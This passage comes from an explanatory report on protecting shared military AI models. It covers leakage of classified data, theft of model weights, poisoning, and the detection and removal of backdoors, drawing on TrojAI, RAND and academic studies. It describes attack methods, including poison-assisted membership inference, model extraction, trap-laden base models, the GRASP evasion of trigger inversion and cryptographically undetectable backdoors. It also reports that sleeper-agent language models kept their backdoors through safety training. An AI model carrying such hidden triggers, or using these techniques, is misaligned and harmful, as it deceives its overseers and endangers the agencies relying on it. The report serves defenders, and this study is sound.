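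In September the Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. He considered it a mistake to have relied on one model (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then, users of the Maven Smart System had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Using several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on each, but if the training plan goes ahead, it also means more models hold secrets and more company staff need clearances.

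Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defence contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. In the uses described publicly so far, commercial models on classified networks still answer questions and analyse material. None of these accounts reports that training on classified data has begun.

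### When one contributor helps another to spy

Attackers can combine poisoning and spying in one operation. Duddu and colleagues define collusion as explicit coordination in which one attacker's results make another's attack work better. In a shared government model, a labeller could poison the training data so that an accomplice with an ordinary user account can find out what another team contributed.

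In a simplified example, an attacker with access to Team A's data has a copy of a photograph of a launcher and wants to know whether another team contributed it. Without poisoning, the finished model might classify the photograph as a launcher with 99 per cent confidence if it was trained on that photograph, and 95 per cent if it was trained only on similar ones. Other influences on the model's confidence can easily hide this four-point difference.

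The attacker therefore adds four copies of the photograph to Team A's batch, all labelled "bus". If the other team did not contribute the photograph, every label on it is "bus", and training pushes the model's confidence in "launcher" towards zero. If the other team did contribute it, one label in five is "launcher", and training pushes the confidence towards 20 per cent. The poisoned copies widen the gap between the two cases from four percentage points to about twenty. Real networks don't follow the labels so exactly, but the poison widens the gap in the same way.

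In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning less than 0.1 per cent of the training data could make inference about a chosen record ten to a hundred times more effective. Their attacks also worked for extracting data. Duddu and colleagues found 28 papers in which poisoning assisted a later attack. They attribute most of the effect to poison either making a record look rarer, so that the model memorises it, or widening the difference between how the model behaves on records inside and outside the training data.

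They also tested five combinations that nobody had tried before, and four worked. The table gives each test's results on one image collection, and shows the best result where the team varied the amount of help.

| What the first attacker does | What the second attacker wants | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model through queries | To tell whether one sex made up 45% or 55% of the training faces | 70% correct | 98–99% correct |
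| Reconstructs training images | To tell whether one sex made up 50% or 90% of the training faces | 63% correct | 88% correct |
| Reconstructs training images | To infer a person's sex from a model trained for another purpose | Score of 69 | Score of 74 |
| Reconstructs training images | To find which images were in the training data | 15 of 1,000 found | 35 of 1,000 found |
| Poisons the training data | To copy the model through queries | Copy agrees with the original on 90% of images | Copy agrees on 82–84% |

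A score of 50 in the third test means guessing, and 100 means no errors. The first result is the most worrying for an intelligence agency, because both attackers needed only to query the model. For the three tests with reconstructed images, the first attacker needed to see inside the model. When reconstructions made up three-quarters of the second attacker's data instead of half, the number of training images found fell from 35 to 21, probably because errors in the reconstructions accumulated.

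The failure in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because poisoning cut the original model's accuracy from 87 to 78 per cent or lower, and the copy of the least poisoned model was about as accurate as its original. It is also unclear how much of the data was poisoned. The results list 5 to 20 per cent, but the description of the experiment gives rates a hundred times smaller.

Duddu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can read a model's weights directly gains nothing from a partner who copies the model through queries. In an agency, many of the engineers who fine-tune the model have this access.

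### A corrupted base model that records later data

A supplier can set a trap for data that do not exist yet. In 2024 Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr showed how to alter a public model so that it would store examples from whatever data its next owner used for fine-tuning. The trap relies on the same division as model inversion. The attacker sets up a computing unit that responds strongly to only a few inputs. When one of these arrives during fine-tuning, the training program changes the unit's weights and its constant in proportion to their slopes:

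change in *w* ÷ change in *b* = (*e* × *x*) ÷ *e* = *x*

The same change shuts the unit down, so that later examples do not overwrite the first. Anyone who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can then recover the stored example from the difference between them. Feng and Tramèr built traps in several kinds of model, including the kind used in modern language models, and recovered individual fine-tuning examples.

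If an attacker has altered a public model to record its training data, an agency that fine-tunes it on secret images could expose them to anyone without clearance who obtains the result. Training an adapter instead should prevent this attack, because the altered weights stay fixed, but an attacker could look for another way to make an adapter record data. Duddu and colleagues cite seven earlier papers in which poisoning or a backdoor made training data easier to reconstruct, so the agency would be unwise to assume that adapters are safe because this one attack fails.

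### What a thief gains from the weights

An outsider who steals the weights gets most of what an insider has. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a US research organisation, uses interviews with 32 experts to examine how to prevent such theft. The weights combine the results of all the computing, data and engineering that went into a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading language models of 2023. Running such a model after stealing it would cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for over 15 trillion tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Nobody could then monitor what the thief did or enforce any restrictions.

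An adversary that stole a military detector could photograph its own vehicles under different nets and paint patterns, run the pictures through the detector and keep the camouflage that works best. It could repeat this thousands of times, and the detector's owner would have no log of it. It could also try to find out what the detector was trained on, using every attack that requires access to the weights.

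Copying the model file is the most direct way to take a model, and the cases of stolen source code described earlier show that trusted engineers sometimes do this. An attacker who cannot reach the file can try training a new model on the existing one's answers. This is called distillation, and security researchers also call it model extraction. In the experiment on small photographs, Duddu and colleagues used one model's answers to train another with a different design. The original model was right 87.4 per cent of the time.

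| Queries | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| 6,250 | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| 12,500 | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| 25,000 | 85.9% | 89.6% |

A copy made with a quarter of the queries was nearly as good as one made with the full set. But the task had only ten categories. With 100 categories, the copy agreed with the original on 67 per cent of images after 25,000 queries. The attacker also had photographs of the same kind as the original's training data, which an analyst would have but most outsiders would not.

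The third route is captured equipment. Military units increasingly run models on drones, vehicles and portable computers, and some train them in the field with GAMBLER. Whoever captures such a device may get the weights, the software that runs them and recent data, and have unlimited time to study them. A model that troops trained that morning on drone video could reveal what they were looking for. If the field model was fine-tuned from a shared base, the captor also learns about every other model built on that base.

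### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels for weights, each defined by the strongest attackers that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
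| 5 | The most capable states in the few operations they care about most |

RAND says a system at any of the first four levels would "likely" stop these attackers or most of their attempts. For level 5, it requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most attempts. A shared model in a defence agency needs at least level 3 because it has many insiders, and most such models would interest foreign intelligence services enough to justify level 4 or 5. The levels cover only theft. RAND's 2024 report left out protection against tampering, so a model could be very hard to steal and still contain a backdoor.

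RAND extended the framework in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five levels for weights, now called WSL1 to WSL5, and added five for the techniques and know-how behind a model. The number of attack methods rose from 38, as counted in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, to 44. An organisation can choose different levels for weights and know-how, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how.

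The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people who reveal techniques in conversation, at conferences or under pressure. The study recommends stricter compartments at each higher level. At level 4, these include encryption that separates compartments, a requirement that two people be present for the most sensitive access, and minimal sharing of resources between compartments. A model that every team trains and uses is the sort of shared resource this advice would reduce. The study also identifies a newer danger, that an internal coding assistant with access to all of an organisation's code may show compartmented material to a user not authorised to see it.

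### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. Consider two training runs that are the same except that only one of them includes a certain photograph. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible models,

probability with the photograph ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it + δ

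and the same is true with the two runs swapped. Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error term used above. The number ε, epsilon, sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller epsilon protects more. The number δ, delta, is a very small allowance for failure.

If an adversary thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the photograph was in the training data, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε), ignoring δ.

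| ε | Highest the estimate can rise from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

With an epsilon of 1, the adversary remains in real doubt. The adversary could in theory be nearly certain at an epsilon of 8, although most actual attacks fall far short of that limit.

To provide this guarantee, the training program computes the slopes for each image separately, scales down any that are too large and adds random noise before it updates the weights. The noise lowers accuracy. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4 per cent accuracy with an epsilon of 8 on the ten-category collection of small photographs, where ordinary training can exceed 95 per cent. Accuracy fell much less when they started from a model already trained on other images. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights and an epsilon of 2, and reported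 that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The noise reduces detection of rare objects most, because it hides details that appear in only a few images. A detector trained with this noise might find trucks almost as well as before but fail to learn a launcher that appears in only ten images. For many intelligence tasks, that would defeat the purpose of the model.

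The guarantee usually covers only one record. For a group of records, epsilon is multiplied by the number of records in the group. If a launcher appears in ten images and epsilon is 1 for each, the epsilon for the launcher is 10, and the estimate in the example could rise to 99.995 per cent. To protect a human source or a whole compartment, engineers must protect everything that came from it as a single unit, which requires far more noise. Differential privacy also doesn't hide broad patterns. If half the training images show one port, a useful model has to learn from that half, and distribution inference can still detect the pattern.

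The great advantage of differential privacy is that its limit on leakage holds whatever the other records contain, even if an accomplice has poisoned them. However, Feng and Tramèr found that an attacker can learn nearly as much as epsilon allows when the base model is corrupted. A team that chooses a large epsilon because known attacks fall short of the limit is therefore relying on the honesty of whoever supplied the base model.

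### Separate models, adapters and libraries

Keeping secrets out of the shared weights gives stronger protection than trying to hide them there. An agency can keep a separate model for each classification level and let data move only to higher levels, so that a Secret model may start from an unclassified one but never the reverse. This approach is simple to explain and check, but it gives users with lower clearances weaker models and makes engineers repeat every improvement several times.

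Adapters can do something similar for compartments, because Team D's images affect only Team D's adapter. The agency must let only cleared users attach that adapter, guard it as closely as the images, and control its outputs. If analysts save the adapter's detections in a common store and engineers use them as training labels for the next version of the shared model, that version will learn indirectly from the secret images.

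Two users with the same clearance level may also need access to different sets of compartments, and ten compartments make 1,024 possible sets. Giving each compartment, rather than each set, its own adapter requires only ten adapters. But an analyst with access to three compartments would use three adapters at once, and adapters that work well alone can interfere with each other. The agency also has to decide whether someone may see results that depend on two compartments together.

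The usual way to limit leaks from a language model is to keep secrets in a library outside it. German describes this method, called retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the system first searches a library that holds only documents the analyst may read. It then passes the relevant passages to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses them to write the answer. Many such systems erase the question and answer when the session ends. The Iraq analyst in Raymond's example would learn nothing about agents in Asia, because neither the library nor the model contains anything about them.

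This is probably the best available arrangement for text. It checks permissions each time someone asks a question, and staff can withdraw a document by deleting it from the library, which is far easier than removing a spilled document from trained weights. But it depends on someone having set the permissions correctly. Most of the people who praise it in German's article also sell parts of it. In April, the Pentagon's own chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, handled only unclassified work and could not search secret libraries elsewhere, though officials hoped to offer AI tools at every classification level.

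A library is less useful for a vehicle detector. The model must already have learned what a launcher looks like, and it cannot learn that from a folder of secret photographs during a search. Field units may also be cut off from the servers that check permissions. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the US Air Force has made automated multi-level security a priority, so that troops can reach the information they need at the right level.

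### Limits on queries, hardware and outbound transfer

Query limits slow down distillation and inference attacks. If each account could submit 100 images a day, collecting the 2,500 answers in the first row of the distillation table would take one account 25 days, or ten accounts working together two and a half days. But an analyst may need to process thousands of images in a morning, so a limit low enough to stop an attacker would also stop the analyst. It is more practical to monitor for unusual patterns, such as one account repeatedly submitting the same image with tiny changes.

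An agency can also reveal less in each answer. Membership inference works best with exact confidence scores, and Duddu and colleagues rank access to the label alone as the weakest form an attacker can have. But analysts use the scores to judge which detections to trust, so hiding them would make their work harder. Rounding the scores to "high", "medium" and "low" might be a reasonable compromise, although an attacker can partly compensate by sending more queries.

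Encrypted hardware protects the weights from people who handle the machines. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a special processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the system's administrator cannot read. This is especially useful for equipment that an enemy might capture, provided the key is not stored in the same equipment. A drone could, for example, receive a key that expires after each mission. The protection has two gaps. Anyone who can still operate the device can query the model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list breaking into secure hardware as an attack method.

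Restricting outbound transfers helps prevent theft because model files are large. RAND argues that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, enough for defenders to notice or prevent copying. The argument is much weaker for the smaller models that many defence teams share. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy each model over a connection limited to 10 million bits a second, assuming two bytes per weight for the smaller files.

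| File | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 1 terabyte | About 9 days |
| Vehicle detector with 100 million weights | 200 megabytes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Adapter with 100 pairs of thin grids | 26 megabytes | 21 seconds |

A detector or an adapter is small enough to fit on any memory stick, so the agency has to control who can read the file at all. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, and recommends interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it. Fine-tuning is harder to confine, but an agency could run it as a central service. Team D would submit its images and receive test results, and operators would attach the finished adapter through the same service. Nobody on the team would need a copy of the main weights. The service would then need clearance for every compartment it trained on, and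 its administrators would become the insiders with the widest access.

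## Can a hidden backdoor be found and removed?

A central fine-tuning service can limit who copies or changes a model, but it cannot detect a backdoor already in the weights. To find one, an agency has to examine the finished model, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. The largest public attempt to automate this work was TrojAI, whose test rounds ran from 2020 to late 2024. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme focused on finished models because many organisations get theirs from suppliers or public sites and cannot see the training data.

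### How TrojAI tested detectors

For each round, testers from the US standards agency NIST and partner laboratories built a collection of clean and backdoored models and split it into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set and kept the other two on NIST's computers. Each competing team submitted its detector in a container, a file holding a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on the withheld models with the network switched off, so the team could not see the models or assist the detector, and then sent back the scores.

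A team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so it might tune its detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set let the testers check for this. They also made later rounds harder by publishing fewer training models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

A detector gives each model a suspicion score between 0 and 1. At first TrojAI ranked detectors by a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent much of their time adjusting their scores to avoid the penalty. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

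Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If each backdoored model is paired with each clean one, the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6. The ROC-AUC is therefore 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a detector that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one gets 1.0.

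### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis assumes that planting a backdoor leaves statistical traces in the weights. The defender first collects clean and backdoored models similar to the suspect one. For each layer of each model, a program computes statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights. An ordinary classifier then learns which combinations of these statistics indicate a backdoor, and the defender applies it to the suspect model. This needs no images and takes little time. One team scanned a whole round of small malware detectors in about ten minutes.

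A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, explained one trace that a backdoor can leave. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each category. If an attacker wants the model to label every image with the trigger as "bus", the "bus" row must respond to the trigger as well as to buses. The weights in that row therefore tend to add up to much more than those in other rows, and a standard outlier test can identify the row.

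Another method is to subtract the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect model and look for patterns in the difference. This suits a shared model because the agency can subtract version 1 from version 2 and examine only what has changed. Fine-tuned copies of the same base model keep similar weights, so a planted change is easier to see.

Models that start from different random weights are harder to compare, because two networks can do the same calculation with their units in a different order. On handwritten-digit classifiers trained this way, the method did little better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.54. Sorting each block of weights by size before the comparison removed the effect of the order and raised the ROC-AUC to 0.87. For models with a common base, where the order already matched, sorting discarded useful information and lowered one result from 1.0 to 0.80.

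Weight analysis works less well on large models, especially when the task is simple, because a backdoor can be spread thinly across weights that the task barely uses. It also needs examples of clean and backdoored models to learn from. An agency that has designed its own vehicle detector would have to train many copies, plant different backdoors in about half of them, and hope that a real attacker's backdoor resembles the planted ones.

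### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights, while this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a pattern on the images. For a classifier, a simple version works as follows:

1. The defender picks a category that the attacker might have chosen, such as "bus", and collects clean images of other objects.
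2. A program lays the same pattern over all of them. At each pixel, altered image = (1 − *m*) × original image + *m* × *p*, where *p* is the pattern's colour and *m* is how strongly it covers the original.
3. The program adjusts *m* and *p* to lower the total of loss(output, "bus") + *λ* × (sum of *m* over all pixels). The first part rewards patterns that make the model answer "bus", and the second rewards small ones. The defender chooses *λ* to balance the two.
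4. The defender repeats the search for every category and compares the patterns.

A large enough pattern can fool almost any classifier, so the main evidence of a backdoor is an unusually small pattern that works. If a patch covering 1 per cent of the picture makes the classifier label every image a bus, while every other category needs a patch of 15 per cent or more, somebody may have planted a backdoor that the small patch triggers.

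The search takes longer when there are many possibilities. In an object detector, the trigger might make the model mistake any type of object for any other, and it might sit in many different places. Older scanners adapted to this task took an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, developed by a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, tries each possibility briefly and continues only with the most promising, which cuts the time to a few hundred seconds. On 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored, it was right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the adapted scanners.

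Text poses a different problem, because a program cannot change a word by a small amount. TrojAI's teams solved this by starting with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and gradually concentrating the weight on one word. For large language models, the Purdue and Massachusetts team searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely, even after an unrelated prompt. Their scanner, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for a continuation that the model produces with abnormally high probability. Its average ROC-AUC on 125 language models was 0.98.

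The table compares good results for the two approaches in the same rounds.

| Type of model and year of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | No result | 1.00 |

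The comparison is rough because different teams produced the scores with their own methods and settings. The 2023 round of object detectors is the closest to a military vehicle detector. It mixed more designs and image collections than the 2022 round, and this variety hurt weight analysis much more than trigger inversion. The perfect score for language models is less impressive because the test set contained only 12 models.

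Trigger inversion also gives investigators a pattern to examine, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. The pattern may be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, a TrojAI group used image-generating AI to make reconstructed triggers look more natural, and 100 people tried to identify each one from a list of eight. They recognised a clownfish patch 92 per cent of the time but a texture like elephant skin only 5 per cent, worse than guessing.

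### Probes and combined detectors

A linear probe checks a model's internal signals while it processes an input. Engineers record the signals at one layer for inputs that set off the backdoor and for inputs that do not, and average each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

direction = average signal with backdoor active − average signal with backdoor inactive

For a new input, the probe multiplies each signal by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the backdoor is active.

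TrojAI's testers tried the probes on 40 language models with 32 layers each. The average ROC-AUC was 0.935 when they used the best layer for each backdoor. The probes reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth layer, so a monitor could raise an alarm before the model had finished processing the prompt. The result depended heavily on how the testers had built the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's text came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later.

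The engineers needed examples of the trigger to build the probe, so the method cannot find an unknown backdoor. The method could help an agency that has found a backdoor but has to keep the model in service until a replacement is ready.

TrojAI's testers also combined the scores of several detectors. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. But the improvement on the test models did not always carry over to the holdout models.

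### Where detection fails

Detectors often relied on how a particular test round built its models and triggers, which differed between rounds. The testers ran each detector from three early rounds of image classifiers on the other two rounds as well. Many that did well on their own round did badly on the others, although one group's detectors carried over better with each round. The teams do not seem to have exploited the blind tests, since the detectors examined for this did about as well on holdout models as on test models.

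Small changes in training could also make a detector fail. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked with a new model design or data source but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. If Team C changes the learning rate for a legitimate reason, a detector that the agency tuned on earlier versions may stop working. The agency should therefore retest its detectors whenever it changes the training code.

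False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models have natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts described earlier, so a search can find patterns that fool them. In ordinary object detectors, such a pattern can succeed more than half the time. ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often succeeded only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, so success rates alone could not distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. One remedy is to check whether the pattern only adds features that normally distinguish one category from another. A pattern that turns trucks into tanks by adding something like a gun barrel is probably natural. This check made one scanner 17 to 41 per cent more accurate.

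False alarms matter even more outside the tests, where backdoors are probably rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, nine alarms in ten are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 models flags nine of the ten backdoored ones and 999 clean ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is then correct, and investigators may start to ignore the alarms.

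Weak backdoors, whose triggers don't work reliably, can also escape detection. TrojAI normally accepted a backdoored model into a round only if its trigger worked reliably, but an attacker may not need that reliability. Hiding a launcher in one image out of three could still be worthwhile if the enemy has few chances to photograph it. The testers therefore ran existing detectors on models they had excluded because their backdoors were too weak.

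For models from 2023 that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference, and the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best detectors all scored 1.0 on the original test set, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to chance. "Weaker" meant only that no trigger in the model worked more than 95 per cent of the time. With so few models, one error has a large effect. If six of the 12 have backdoors and one of those scores below all the clean models, the ROC-AUC drops from 1.0 to 0.83.

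Attackers can also design backdoors to evade trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger by following the model's responses to images that nearly contain it. One TrojAI team designed an attack called GRASP, which changes how sharply the model responds to those images. GRASP defeated inversion methods that work this way without making the backdoor less effective.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *The Last Line of Defense* and found that very few tested a defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. More than 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on one or both of two collections of tiny pictures, and only about 20 per cent on the standard large collection, ImageNet. The researchers also ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and found that the defences' performance varied a great deal with the data and the model. An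 agency should therefore test any defence on its own kind of imagery before relying on it.

### Scanning larger language models

TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion weights. Reese and colleagues say the areas the programme mostly left out include models above about seven billion weights, reasoning models and agents. They call the security of large language models an unsolved problem, despite the perfect scores in 2024. Each trigger in the 2024 round was a fixed phrase that produced fixed text. Attackers can now use a whole topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which a search for one phrase would miss.

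Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a newer scanner for language models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data and then tests short extracts from them as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes the output much less random and often still works when part of the trigger is missing.

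Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, which makes it more practical than a linear probe, but it works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes the model put a different flaw into each program it writes would be harder to find, and probably more useful to a spy.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

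Scanners may never find every backdoor, however much they improve. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. The checker reads part of each image, for instance the last digits of some pixel values, as a signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who can only submit images would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, and as long as secure signatures exist, no realistic number of tests will produce a forgery. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the checker.

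The team's other backdoor is also hidden from people who can read the weights, but it works only in a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution than usual, which depends on a secret key, and then trains the rest of the network honestly. To tell the two distributions apart, a defender would have to solve a version of "learning with errors", the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small random mistakes. Much of the newest encryption relies on the same problem being hard. Object detectors train all their layers, so this proof does not cover them directly.

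Goldwasser's two proofs still stand, although AI systems refuted several well-known assumptions about hard problems in October 2026. Her proofs assume only that nobody can forge signatures or solve learning with errors in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The most important refuted assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. The new method is faster than the hypothesis allowed, but nobody has shown that it runs in polynomial time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses with a proof that an Anthropic model produced. Computers could already solve both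 problems in polynomial time, and the exponents in the running times fell only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In a simplified version, suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input *x*, such as 3 × *x*₁ + 2 × *x*₂. The defender picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *x* − *r*, and averages the two answers:

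answer for *x* = (answer for *x* + *r*, plus answer for *x* − *r*) ÷ 2

For a linear function, this average is exactly right. The model never receives *x* itself, so a trigger in *x* is very unlikely to have any effect. The method requires the model to be right on most inputs and the correct answers to closely follow a known type of formula, and nobody has such a formula for whether a picture shows a tank.

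Backdoors that come from poisoned data are weaker than these theoretical ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who uses a secret rule to decide which inputs set off the backdoor. If the rule enters training only through the labels, a model that acquires the backdoor has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

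Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret multiplier, added up the results and divided the total by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

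| Rule, with 10,000 poisoned triggers | Attacked model's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The models attacked using the hard rule had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new lists, so the backdoor was useless to the attacker too.

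This result helps defenders less than it may seem to, because real investigators rarely have thousands of labelled triggers. It also concerns working out the rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. Kaneko also tried a defender who started with no examples and used trigger inversion to find likely ones. This worked well for triggers that combined up to eight pieces of text, although it usually took more examples, and it mostly failed for triggers that combined ten.

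The theory suggests which contributors need the closest watch. In the four-team example, Team B changes only labels, so it could not plant a backdoor protected by cryptography. Team A also chooses images, and Kaneko's result rules this out for Team A only if those images come from the same distribution as those that later trigger the backdoor. Team C controls the training code, including its random numbers, and a vendor controls the weights, so either could in principle use methods that the result does not rule out.

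### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model because a scanner has flagged it may be impractical, so TrojAI's last year included tests of removal. The programme scored each method by its fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack success rate removed × share of normal performance kept

If a method cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

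The simplest remedy is to train the model further on trusted, clean data. This often fails because clean images barely change the weights that respond only to the trigger. A method called selective amnesia first trains the model on clean images with random labels until it can no longer do its task and the backdoor no longer works, then retrains it with correct labels. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave after a trigger, then tried to correct them with standard safety training. The backdoors persisted, and training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

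Pruning removes computing units that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those that are inactive on clean images but respond to a reconstructed trigger. It can greatly reduce accuracy when the model also uses those units for ordinary inputs. In TrojAI's test on image classifiers, a simple form of pruning left the attack working 24 per cent of the time and cut accuracy on clean models to 51 per cent. The method's fidelity was 0.52.

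Defenders can use distillation too, by training a new or partly repaired model (the student) on the responses of the suspect model (the teacher) to clean inputs. If the trigger never appears, the student has less chance to learn the attacker's rule. One published method needed only 5 per cent of the clean training data. But the student may still not be clean. The German-language experiment described earlier showed that behaviour can pass from teacher to student through output that seems unrelated to it.

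Input filtering leaves the model unchanged and tries to block or disrupt the trigger. One TrojAI team blurred each image, because many triggers consist of fine, sharp detail. This would be risky for satellite imagery, where blurring could also erase a vehicle that may be only a few pixels wide. A more ambitious method compares the model's internal signals for each image with those for 300 reference images, then either rejects the image or corrects the signals. With the correcting version, the attack worked only 7 per cent of the time and accuracy stayed at 96 per cent or more. However, that version was trained on 288 similar models, half with known backdoors, and few agencies would have such a collection.

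Large language models were much harder to repair. In TrojAI's test of 21 such models, the best method had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the attack working 66 per cent of the time on average. Another entry reduced that to about 40 per cent, but the repaired models scored 25 per cent on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing.

The best method scored only 0.52, and even that overstates how well it repaired the models. The formula counts a clean model as fully repaired, and the published averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean. Leaving every model untouched would therefore have scored about 0.43.

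None of these methods can show that a model is free of backdoors. TrojAI could measure how often an attack still worked because its testers had planted the backdoor and knew the trigger. An agency with a suspect model can test only the triggers it has found or guessed. Even if one of those stops working, the model may still respond to another trigger or to a slightly different version of the same one. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot guarantee complete removal, which remains an unsolved problem.

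Trying to remove a backdoor usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, even if the model never had one. An agency with good records may do better to rebuild the model from data, code and weights whose origin and handling it can verify.

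## How can each change be checked, recorded and undone?

An agency can rebuild a damaged model only if it kept good records and clean copies from before the damage. In the four-team example, Team A's batch of 20,000 new images should pass several checks before it goes into version 2, each of which catches only some problems.

### Who may submit, approve and release

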